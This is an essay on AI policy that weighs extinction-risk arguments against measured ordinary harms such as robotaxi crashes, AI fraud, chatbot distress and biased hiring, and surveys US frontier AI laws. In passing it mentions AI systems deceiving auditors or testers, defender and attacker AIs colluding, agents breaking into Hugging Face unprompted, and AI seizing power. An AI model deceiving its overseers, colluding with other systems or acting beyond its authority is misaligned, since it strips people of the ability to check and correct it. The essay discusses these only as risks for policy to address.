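The two principles can both hold because they apply to different decisions. Price's principle is about which dangers deserve investigation, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is about what the state may impose. A doctor in Price's emergency room will keep a patient on a slight suspicion that something is wrong, but she needs much stronger evidence before she operates on his heart. Similarly, a government can fund research into whether AI could escape human control and still refuse to ban a model until somebody shows that the ban would help.

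To investigate whether a company's most capable model is dangerous, inspectors may need a law that forces the company to give them access. Such a law restricts the company's freedom, though far less than a ban would, so it seems reasonable to demand more evidence for it than for a research grant and less than for a ban.

Both principles are also incomplete. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, leaving companies alone is the neutral choice. But if advanced AI is dangerous, its makers are imposing a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, and reasonable people can reject the belief that it is safe as well as the belief that it is dangerous. A legislator can't use Price's principle alone to decide how much to spend. The money has other uses, so she has to compare the cost of each measure with the harm it is likely to prevent.

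### A break-even calculation

The figures in this example are invented. A safety measure costs $20 billion a year, including any benefits of AI that it delays. A catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. If each life counts as $1 million, the loss is $8,000 trillion. The measure cuts the yearly risk by 1% of its current level, so a risk of 2% would fall to 1.98%.

The *break-even probability* is the yearly risk above which the measure is worth its cost:

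break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

One percent of $8,000 trillion is $80 trillion, and $20 billion divided by $80 trillion is 0.00025, so the measure is worth its cost if the yearly risk is greater than 1 in 4,000. The smoke detector example used the same calculation but assumed that getting out of bed would remove the whole risk, rather than one percent of it.

Most published estimates cover a period longer than a year. A constant risk of 1 in 4,000 a year would add up to about 1.8% by 2100. The measure would therefore fail using the superforecasters' median from the 2022 tournament (0.38%) and pass using the AI experts' (3%).

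The result changes greatly if the measure works better or worse than expected:

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even risk per year | The same risk added up to 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 in 40,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1 in 4,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 400 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 40 (2.5%) | 85% |
| None, or the measure raises the risk | No probability is high enough | None |

At 0.01%, the measure makes sense only to someone who thinks catastrophe by 2100 is much more likely than not. If the measure raises the risk, no probability of catastrophe can justify it, and the more dangerous AI is, the more harm the measure does. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions on AI development would raise the risk. A ban in one country, for example, might give the lead to less careful developers elsewhere.

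Doubt about whether the measure would lower or raise the risk can greatly increase the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 60% chance that the measure cuts the risk by 1% and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by 1%. On average, it cuts the risk by 0.2%, so the break-even probability rises from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 800.

Effectiveness therefore matters as much as probability, since halving either one halves the benefit. A useless law isn't worth supporting even if p(doom) is 50%, but an effective one may be worth supporting at 1%. Effectiveness is also easier to study, because auditors can measure how much planted misconduct a company's monitors catch, whereas nobody can observe how often AI causes extinction.

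The same formula helps reconcile Price with Narayanan and Kapoor. If the yearly risk were 1 in 10 million, a figure borrowed from Price's aviation example, removing all of it would be worth $800 million a year. That would pay for a lot of research but would not nearly justify the $20 billion measure. The more a measure costs, the more it must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. The formula doesn't settle whether the state has the right to impose a measure, even one whose benefits exceed its costs.

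The dollar figures are also debatable. US agencies commonly value a life at more than $10 million when they assess regulations, and using that value would lower the break-even to below 1 in 40,000. But they base such values largely on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death slightly, or accept as payment for a slight increase, and it isn't clear that the same figure applies to the death of everyone.

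With stakes this large, even a modest probability can seem to justify almost any measure. At a yearly risk of 1 in 4,000, a measure that removed the whole risk would be worth up to $2 trillion a year. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a 1% risk could appear to justify halting AI development, although nobody has a sound method for estimating that risk. It is safer to use the formula to question advocates than to set a budget. A legislator can ask supporters of a measure what share of the risk it would remove, and opponents how low the risk would have to be for them to be right.

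### People who do not exist yet

The calculation so far includes only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent all later generations. Russell cites a 2003 paper in which Bostrom considered a future where humanity settles the stars. By Bostrom's most conservative estimate, cutting the risk of losing that future by one in a trillion trillion would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly.

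With numbers like these, almost any reduction in the risk outweighs almost any present good, which is the same problem Pascal's mugger raised. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it, so he doesn't need to claim magical powers as the original mugger did.

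A more restrained version might count 1,000 future people for each person alive now and value each life equally. This makes the loss about 1,000 times larger, so the break-even probability for the original measure falls from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 4 million. Even the version that removes only 0.01% of the risk would break even at about 1 in 40,000. A measure that raises the risk would look about 1,000 times worse, so anyone who counts future people still needs to check whether a measure works.

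People disagree about whether to count unborn people this way. Some think that a person who is never born loses nothing. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* argues that someone who ignores tiny probabilities should still give weight to the far future. A legislator can leave the question open, because in the invented case a measure that removed 1% of the risk was worth its cost at a 1 in 4,000 chance of catastrophe, counting only people alive today. If a proposal is worth its cost only when its supporters count trillions of unborn people, she should look much harder at the probability and effectiveness they have assumed.

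## Measuring the ordinary risks

Ordinary risks are easier to study than the chance of extinction, though published figures often measure less than they appear to. To measure a risk properly, a researcher needs five things:

1. a defined harm, such as a crash that injures someone
2. a count of how often it happens
3. a *denominator*, meaning the amount of activity behind the count, such as miles driven
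4. a severity, so that a dented bumper and a death don't count the same
5. a comparison with what would have happened without AI

Four harms show how quickly these run out:

| Harm | Count | Denominator | Severity | Comparison without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes of driverless cars | Companies must report them | Miles, which one company publishes | Injuries and deaths | Human drivers in the same cities |
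| AI-assisted fraud | Complaints that mention AI | None, since nobody counts attempts | Dollars lost | None |
| Chatbots worsening mental distress | None, only estimates of users in distress | Weekly users | Unknown | None |
| Discrimination in automated decisions | Lawsuits and scattered studies | Seldom published | Seldom recorded | Human decisions, in a few studies |

### Driverless cars

The Google-owned taxi company Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The number tripled because Waymo put more cars on the road. Its reported crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. But that fall is exaggerated, because in June 2025 the federal government stopped requiring companies to report many trivial collisions.

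The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, had a human at the wheel or weren't really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. For the remaining 736, they judged from the descriptions whether a reasonable person would have told the police, and answered yes or maybe for only 22%. This step was necessary because around half of human drivers' crashes go unreported (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

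By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million in the same areas and years, excluding freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, though that result is based on two crashes.

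Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. But about half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and it finds 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. This is a good answer, although it relies on the company's own analysis.

Over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. The expected number depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are defensible, since dense streets are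 more dangerous, but they make the benchmark about five times as high. Waymo puts its reduction in injury crashes there at 90%, while the IIHS figures imply 76%. We can safely conclude that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on these streets, but anyone quoting the size of the benefit should also say who chose the benchmark.

This conclusion applies to one company. No other operator publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a rate, and Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their launch in Austin. The average human driver is also a weak standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Crash figures also leave out some injuries. Engadget cites a TechCrunch report that dozens of test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, were injured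 in 2025, some with sprains and whiplash from sudden stops.

### AI-assisted fraud

The FBI's $893 million total for AI-related scams in 2025 measures the severity of the harm but little else. It covers complaints that "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, so it omits victims who never suspected that the voice on the phone was a clone and may include some who wrongly blamed AI.

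The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The 22,364 AI complaints were 2.2% of that total but accounted for 4.3% of the losses. The average AI complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The kind of crime may explain much of this difference, because investment scams tend to be expensive with or without AI. iTnews reports that they accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, or 71%, compared with about 41% of all losses.

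Nobody knows how many scams criminals attempt, which makes it hard to choose a remedy. Losses could rise by the same amount whether AI lets a gang make ten times as many calls or makes each call ten times as convincing. Blocking calls should help in the first case, but in the second, families would do better to agree on a password.

It is also unclear how much of the official $893 million would have been stolen without AI. A gang that clones a grandson's voice today might have impersonated him unaided ten years ago. To use invented percentages, if 70% of the money would have been stolen anyway, AI caused about $270 million of the losses. But if AI also caused 5% of the $20 billion in losses where nobody mentioned it, that would add $1 billion. The harm caused by AI could therefore be well below or well above the official figure. Investigators could narrow the range by checking a random sample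 of all fraud complaints for AI use, whether or not the victim mentioned it.

The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, puts losses from romance scams at $929 million, slightly more than the AI total. The two overlap because the AI figure covers more than one type of crime. News reports can misstate even well-established figures. HSToday reports that losses among people over 60 rose 37% to $7.7 billion, while AARP, the American association for older people, gives the same total but a rise of about 60%. AARP is right, since the FBI's figure for 2024 was just under $4.9 billion.

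### Chatbots and people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied the first two percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

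The arithmetic is correct, but 1.2 million is an estimate of how many people in distress talked to ChatGPT. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT made any of them suicidal, or whether talking to it helped or harmed them. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each episode lasted five or six weeks, roughly 0.15% of adults would be in one during any given week, which matches OpenAI's figure. If episodes are usually shorter, suicide planning would appear more common among ChatGPT's users than among US adults. But not everyone who is planning suicide tells a chatbot, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that the two groups are alike.

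The estimate also depends on software that sorts conversations, and OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are at risk. A detector that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, about 700 people, will flag 1,500 in total, or 0.15% of users. Nearly half of the people flagged are not at risk, and the detector has missed 200 who are. These error rates are invented because OpenAI gives only the resulting estimate, which it says may change materially as its methods improve. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would overstate the yearly one, because many people will appear in more than one week.

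In one lawsuit, a family alleges that ChatGPT guided their teenage son to take his own life. The transcripts may be strong evidence about what happened to him, but individual cases can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, around 70,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Raising or lowering their risk by 1% would change the number of deaths by about 700 a year, which current statistics would not reveal.

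To show that an AI product causes harm, researchers would need to compare similar people who differ only in their exposure to it. Comparing heavy chatbot users with light users isn't enough, because lonely people may turn to chatbots more. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 people and reported in 2025 that those who used the chatbot more were lonelier. But the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so loneliness could have led to the heavier use.

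Because it would be unethical to give vulnerable people a chatbot believed to be harmful, a company could choose at random which users get a new safeguard first. Outside researchers could then compare suicide attempts in the two groups, using health records with the users' consent. About 0.6% of American adults attempt suicide in a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in that rate, the study would need roughly 270,000 people in each group for a year. A university would struggle to recruit that many, but OpenAI has enough users. Researchers could also check whether emergency visits for self-harm change when a chatbot goes offline or gets a major update, which would be cheaper but give weaker evidence.

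OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new model met those standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. The 9% failure rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to make the model fail. These figures also depend on standards the company wrote, and the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The results are evidence about what ChatGPT writes, and nobody has shown how much its responses change what users do.

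### Discrimination in automated decisions

Discrimination is the hardest of the four harms to measure, partly because people disagree about what counts. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. The company behind COMPAS replied that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

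Both sides can be right. For example, two groups might each have 100 defendants, of whom 50 in the first and 20 in the second will reoffend. A program flags 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group go on to reoffend, so it treats the groups equally by the company's standard. But it has wrongly flagged 24 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend (48%), compared with 8 of 80 in the second (10%). When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can equalise all of these measures. Anyone measuring the harm therefore has to choose first which kind of inequality to count.

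Researchers can measure a program's discrimination well when they have both its scores and the outcomes for the people it scored. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had both for a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. They reported in *Science* in 2019 that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The program predicted future medical costs instead of illness, and the health system had spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the black share of patients selected automatically for extra help from 18% to 47%.

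Such access is rare, so most evidence about hiring comes from experiments. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had language models rank real résumés under different names. The models favored white-associated names in 85% of tests and black-associated names in 9%. For comparison, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers. The employers contacted applicants with distinctively black names about two percentage points less often.

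The two studies measured different things, so the models' far worse result doesn't show that they are less fair than human recruiters. The 85% is the share of tests in which the models preferred one group, not the share of applicants who lost an interview. A model that always ranked white applicants slightly higher would favor them in 100% of tests, yet might change few decisions if the employer interviewed everyone in the top half. The two percentage points in the recruiter study measure lost opportunities. To find out whether AI makes hiring more or less fair, researchers would need to run that kind of experiment at the same employers before and after they adopt an AI tool.

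A federal lawsuit accuses the software company Workday of discriminating against older job applicants. According to a May 2025 court order in the case, Workday said its tools had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications. The order let other applicants join the case but did not find that anyone had suffered discrimination. The 1.1 billion figure doesn't measure harm on its own, because most applications fail whoever reads them. Measuring harm would require the rejection rate by age for equally qualified people, which employers have little reason to publish when it might be used against them in court. Researchers who checked 391 employers covered by New York City's law on hiring software found that only 18 had posted bias audits. Employers can often decide for themselves whether the law applies to their tools, so this count doesn't show how many broke it.

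### What incident databases record

When there is no official count, journalists often turn to incident databases. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, lists alleged harms and near-harms involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news story. Editors then decide whether it qualifies and whether it belongs to an incident already on the list.

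The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. Its software scans news from around the world, picks out articles that appear to describe harm from AI, and groups those about the same event. The OECD separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where it plausibly could happen. Neither collection is based on the kind of investigation an air accident board would carry out, and both depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

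The total number of entries is hard to interpret because one entry can be a fake celebrity advertisement and the next a death. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may count as a single entry even though about 700 agents took part. OpenAI's 1.2 million distressed users wouldn't add 1.2 million entries, because almost none of them will be in the news.

Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. More harm could explain this, but so could more reporting. If 1,000 harmful events happen every year and journalists cover 10% of them in one year and 20% in the next, the count doubles while the harm stays the same. Reporting can also fall when incidents such as deepfake scams become too common to make the news. AI use has grown quickly too, so the harm per use could be falling even if total harm is rising.

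Researchers can partly correct for events missing from the databases with a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The biologists catch, tag and release some fish, then see how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one database lists 200 events and another lists 300, with 60 in both. The second database includes 60 of the first one's 200 events, or 30%. If its 300 events are also 30% of all events, the total is about 1,000. This assumes that the two databases collect events independently. Because both rely on news, they tend to include the same famous cases, so the estimate would be too low.

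Incident databases are much better for learning what kinds of failure occur than for measuring the overall level of risk. A single well-documented case proves that something can happen, and a hospital buying diagnostic software can look up how similar products went wrong. But a legislator can't reliably tell from the annual total of incidents whether AI risk is rising or falling.

### How careful measurement can still mislead

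Companies hold most of the data on these harms, and they choose what to publish. Waymo releases its mileage and lists the federal reports behind its results, so outsiders can check them. IIHS did its own analysis and also found a large benefit, though not an identical one. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's estimates in the same way, because the conversations are private. The estimates may still be accurate, and some reflect badly on the company, but it could stop publishing them at any time. Judging companies by their disclosures alone is also risky, because one that looks for distressed users and reports a million of them appears more dangerous than a rival that never looked.

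Some harms are spread so thinly that no victim notices. Suppose a million people apply for jobs through a biased hiring tool that lowers each applicant's chance of an interview by a tenth of a percentage point. About 1,000 of them lose an interview, but none of them can tell, so nobody files a complaint or calls a reporter, and the harm doesn't appear in any incident database. Only someone who can see all the decisions together could find it.

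When some harms have figures and others don't, people tend to treat the missing figures as zeros. The FBI counted $893 million in AI-related fraud, but there is no comparable figure for people wrongly refused loans or for genuine videos that nobody believes any more. A committee may then spend its time on fraud because it has been counted, without any evidence that it is the larger problem. It would be more honest to list the uncounted harms as "unknown" and ask what it would cost to measure them.

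A risk that is easy to count can still be a major one. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or about 100 a day, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). Few risks are measured better, and few harms from AI so far come close in size. Excessive caution about AI can therefore lead to deaths too. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, each year of unnecessary delay allows some crashes that they would have prevented, and databases of AI incidents won't include those victims.

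### What a good record leaves out

Rare harms are hard to measure, even with a long record. The national traffic death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, which implies about three deaths over the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven. If the cars were as deadly as average traffic, there would still be a 5% chance of no deaths. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, none of them apparently Waymo's fault. The comparison is rough, since the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

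Crash rates are even less informative about failures that hit many cars at once. One driver falling asleep doesn't affect drivers in other cities, but one faulty update can reach a whole fleet overnight. A malfunction in Wuhan, China, stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road. Suppose a fleet has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of receiving an update that kills 20,000 people. This adds an average of 20 deaths a year, but there is a 99% chance that ten years of crash figures would show no sign of it.

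Near misses can reveal such weaknesses earlier, as the eroded seals on the space shuttle could have. Waymo's cars drove past school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing, and in November 2025 the company finished installing a software fix across its fleet. Federal regulators later opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents came after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Driving past a stopped school bus rarely causes a crash, so a company with an excellent crash rate can still have this problem.

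A good record on ordinary harms can't rule out an extreme scenario. Millions of safe driverless taxi rides or harmless conversations are evidence that those uses are safe, but they hardly test whether people could regain control of a far more capable system. A bad record doesn't make extinction much more likely, either. Bias in a hiring tool is a good reason to fix such tools, but it provides almost no evidence that AI will seize power.

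## Choosing oversight that is justified on either view

A legislator who can't tell whether AI might ever cause an extreme scenario still has to vote on AI bills. She can start with measures that would be worth having even if the extreme risk were zero. The argument for passing them now has three premises:

1. AI already causes some harms.
2. Some remedies are worth their cost because of those harms alone.
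3. Those remedies are still worth their cost however likely an extreme scenario is.

If all three are true, she can vote for these remedies today, and so can a colleague whose p(doom) is 50 times hers.

### Testing the premises

AI-assisted fraud and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face show that AI already causes some harm, though not that it does more harm than good. A useful technology can still benefit from safety measures, as cars did from seat belts.

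Some remedies are more likely than others to pay for themselves. Suppose banks and phone companies could share reports of AI-assisted scams for $20 million a year. The scheme would break even if it prevented just over 2% of the $893 million in losses that the FBI counted for 2025, which seems achievable.

The best-known AI safety laws are harder to justify this way because they have little to do with fraud or biased hiring. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't help someone who is tricked by a cloned voice into wiring money. A legislator who thinks extinction is impossible could still support SB 53 to help prevent large AI-assisted cyberattacks, but she shouldn't count reduced fraud losses among its benefits.

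If a remedy could make an extreme scenario more likely, a legislator can't assume it is worthwhile whatever the extreme risk. Promoting open models, which anyone can download, may be an example. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it if AI is a normal technology, but concede that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. An audit could also backfire if a company took a pass as proof of safety and gave the model more freedom. The legislator therefore has to ask whether a remedy could add to the extreme risk, but she doesn't need to know how large that risk is.

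Even where the premises hold and the remedies are worth adopting on either view, they may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. If a future system could deceive its auditors, a law requiring audits would leave most of the danger in place. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about using AI for defence, arguing that if the defenders' AI and the attackers' AI both have goals their makers did not intend, the two systems might make a deal with each other.

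The argument also does not justify every rule. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", because software that only reads scanned forms would then face the same rules as software that makes important decisions. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, complains of laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

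CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. Anyone who doubts that state laws slow adoption that much has little reason to accept the total.

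### Resilience

*Resilience* is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor argued for it in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of AI's economic effects but thought the technology's dangers could justify "extraordinary" rules to keep some products off the market.

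Their main example is computer security. When the internet let worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) do billions of dollars of damage, software makers responded by building safer browsers and operating systems, fixing flaws faster and paying outsiders to report them. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Security researchers also had automated tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders could use them better because they had fuller access to their own systems.

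The transition was painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may give attackers the advantage again. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which can't defend themselves the way technology companies can.

In the security example, a good record with the older tools is limited evidence about agents. Those tools found flaws for a person to use, while the agents in July broke into a company without anyone telling them to.

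The biological example is stronger. A terrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can track dangerous materials, require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and pay trusted experts to look for ways around these checks. These measures help whether the terrorist learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the alternative, *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. It partly worked for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also think a single breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat nonproliferation. If restrictions delay access by only a few months, the important question is how defenders use that time.

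The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI more widely would help governments respond to a crisis. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists faster in a world with a few large banks or in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a fair objection to relying on open models, but it doesn't affect the case for DNA screening or safer hospital computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose all restrictions. They suggest three signs that a measure is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification:

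- It restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

An emergency order banning open models would show all three. By contrast, they consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and think it could give defenders time to prepare.

They also admit that governments have neglected resilience. Legislators have to fund it and many agencies have to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This is a serious problem for their plan, because hospitals can't rely on defences that nobody has paid for. A legislator who votes against a licensing bill because they think resilience is better should also vote to fund resilience.

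In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) considers futures between abundance and extinction. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of *normal accidents*, failures that become inevitable when complex systems are so tightly connected that small faults combine in unforeseen ways. AI incidents costing millions or billions of dollars each could add up to a large part of AI's value. Jackson argues that a country that handles such incidents well might gain more in the long run than one that builds advanced AI first.

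He also expects resilience to matter more as the risks become more severe. That is true only up to a point, because recovery from extinction is impossible. But resilience could make extinction less likely, because an AI system trying to take power might need to exploit the same software flaws and badly guarded laboratories as a human criminal.

### Whether speculative risks can wait

The AI Futures Project also objects that the category of speculative risks, those that research might yet show to be zero, is incoherent. Narayanan and Kapoor don't count nuclear war as speculative, yet the middle half of forecasts on the website Metaculus for the chance of one before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%. They also treat the erosion of social trust as a serious risk of AI, though nobody knows whether AI will reduce trust or increase it.

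The objection succeeds against anyone who would leave a risk out of policy just because it is speculative. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations, which include research to reduce the uncertainty and readiness to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

The argument for oversight on either view supports measures that are good in both cases, but it doesn't show that only those measures are justified. Rejecting all others would treat the extreme risk as zero whenever reducing it meant giving something up, however strong the evidence became. The AI Futures Project accepts that people should cooperate on whatever helps both sides, but wants the possibility of catastrophe to count when there is a real trade-off.

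The two camps agree on many practical measures. The Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", since both sides want more international cooperation and want companies to be more open about their models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

### Agreeing on a law for different reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows a term from constitutional law for this kind of cooperation, the *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such agreements suit urgent problems when nobody expects to resolve the underlying dispute soon. One of the paper's examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

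They argue that experts have more influence when they unite behind specific policies. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defence systems agreed closely on their policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. Nanotechnology researchers let a public quarrel between two scientists define their field in the early 2000s. These cases are hand-picked, and the treaty also depended on what the American and Soviet governments wanted.

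Stix and Maas suggest cooperation on military uses of AI, on disinformation and on how to handle publishing AI research that criminals could misuse. Someone worried about fraud and someone worried about an AI takeover could agree on the same rule for cautious publishing.

According to Stix and Maas, such agreements have three weaknesses. One is that they can be brittle, because nobody has worked out where the agreement ends. Suppose two legislators vote for mandatory audits, the first to find security flaws and the second to find early signs of a takeover. They cooperate until an audit finds that a model has tried to deceive its testers. The first then wants to fix the model and release it, while the second wants to stop its development. They could avoid some of this conflict by specifying in the law what happens after a failed audit.

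An agreement can also come too early and end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Or it can be too vague to matter, like the principle that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which doesn't commit companies to anything as a certification scheme with named safety tests would. Keith reports that in December 2026, a Republican state legislator, a privacy advocate and Schruers of CCIA agreed on a Washington panel that AI needs more oversight. But a bill would also have to settle who provides that oversight and whether federal law overrides state law, and they disagreed about both.

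### The laws and the White House accord

At the start of December 2026, the United States had several state laws on the most capable AI models, often called *frontier models*, but no comprehensive federal law.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
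| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted | Safety audits |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models in effect since August 2025 | For the most powerful models, risk assessment and reports of serious incidents |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee |

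The history of SB 53 suggests that some measures can win agreement when others can't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). He then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*). SB 53 put all three into law. Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator on the Washington panel, proposed a bill in Utah with the same three elements. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 but plans to bring it back.

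Illinois went further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But states can also weaken laws on ordinary harms. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI Act with one based mainly on giving people notice, and the privacy group EPIC said this removed many important testing and safety requirements.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a Justice Department task force and a proposed policy statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for AI developers. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori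 Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, and her party takes control of both houses of Congress in January.

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House accord with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is not legally enforceable. It also specifies no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test.

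The public can at least check whether the companies meet their deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). In January, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, what the auditor was allowed to see and whether anyone will publish the findings.

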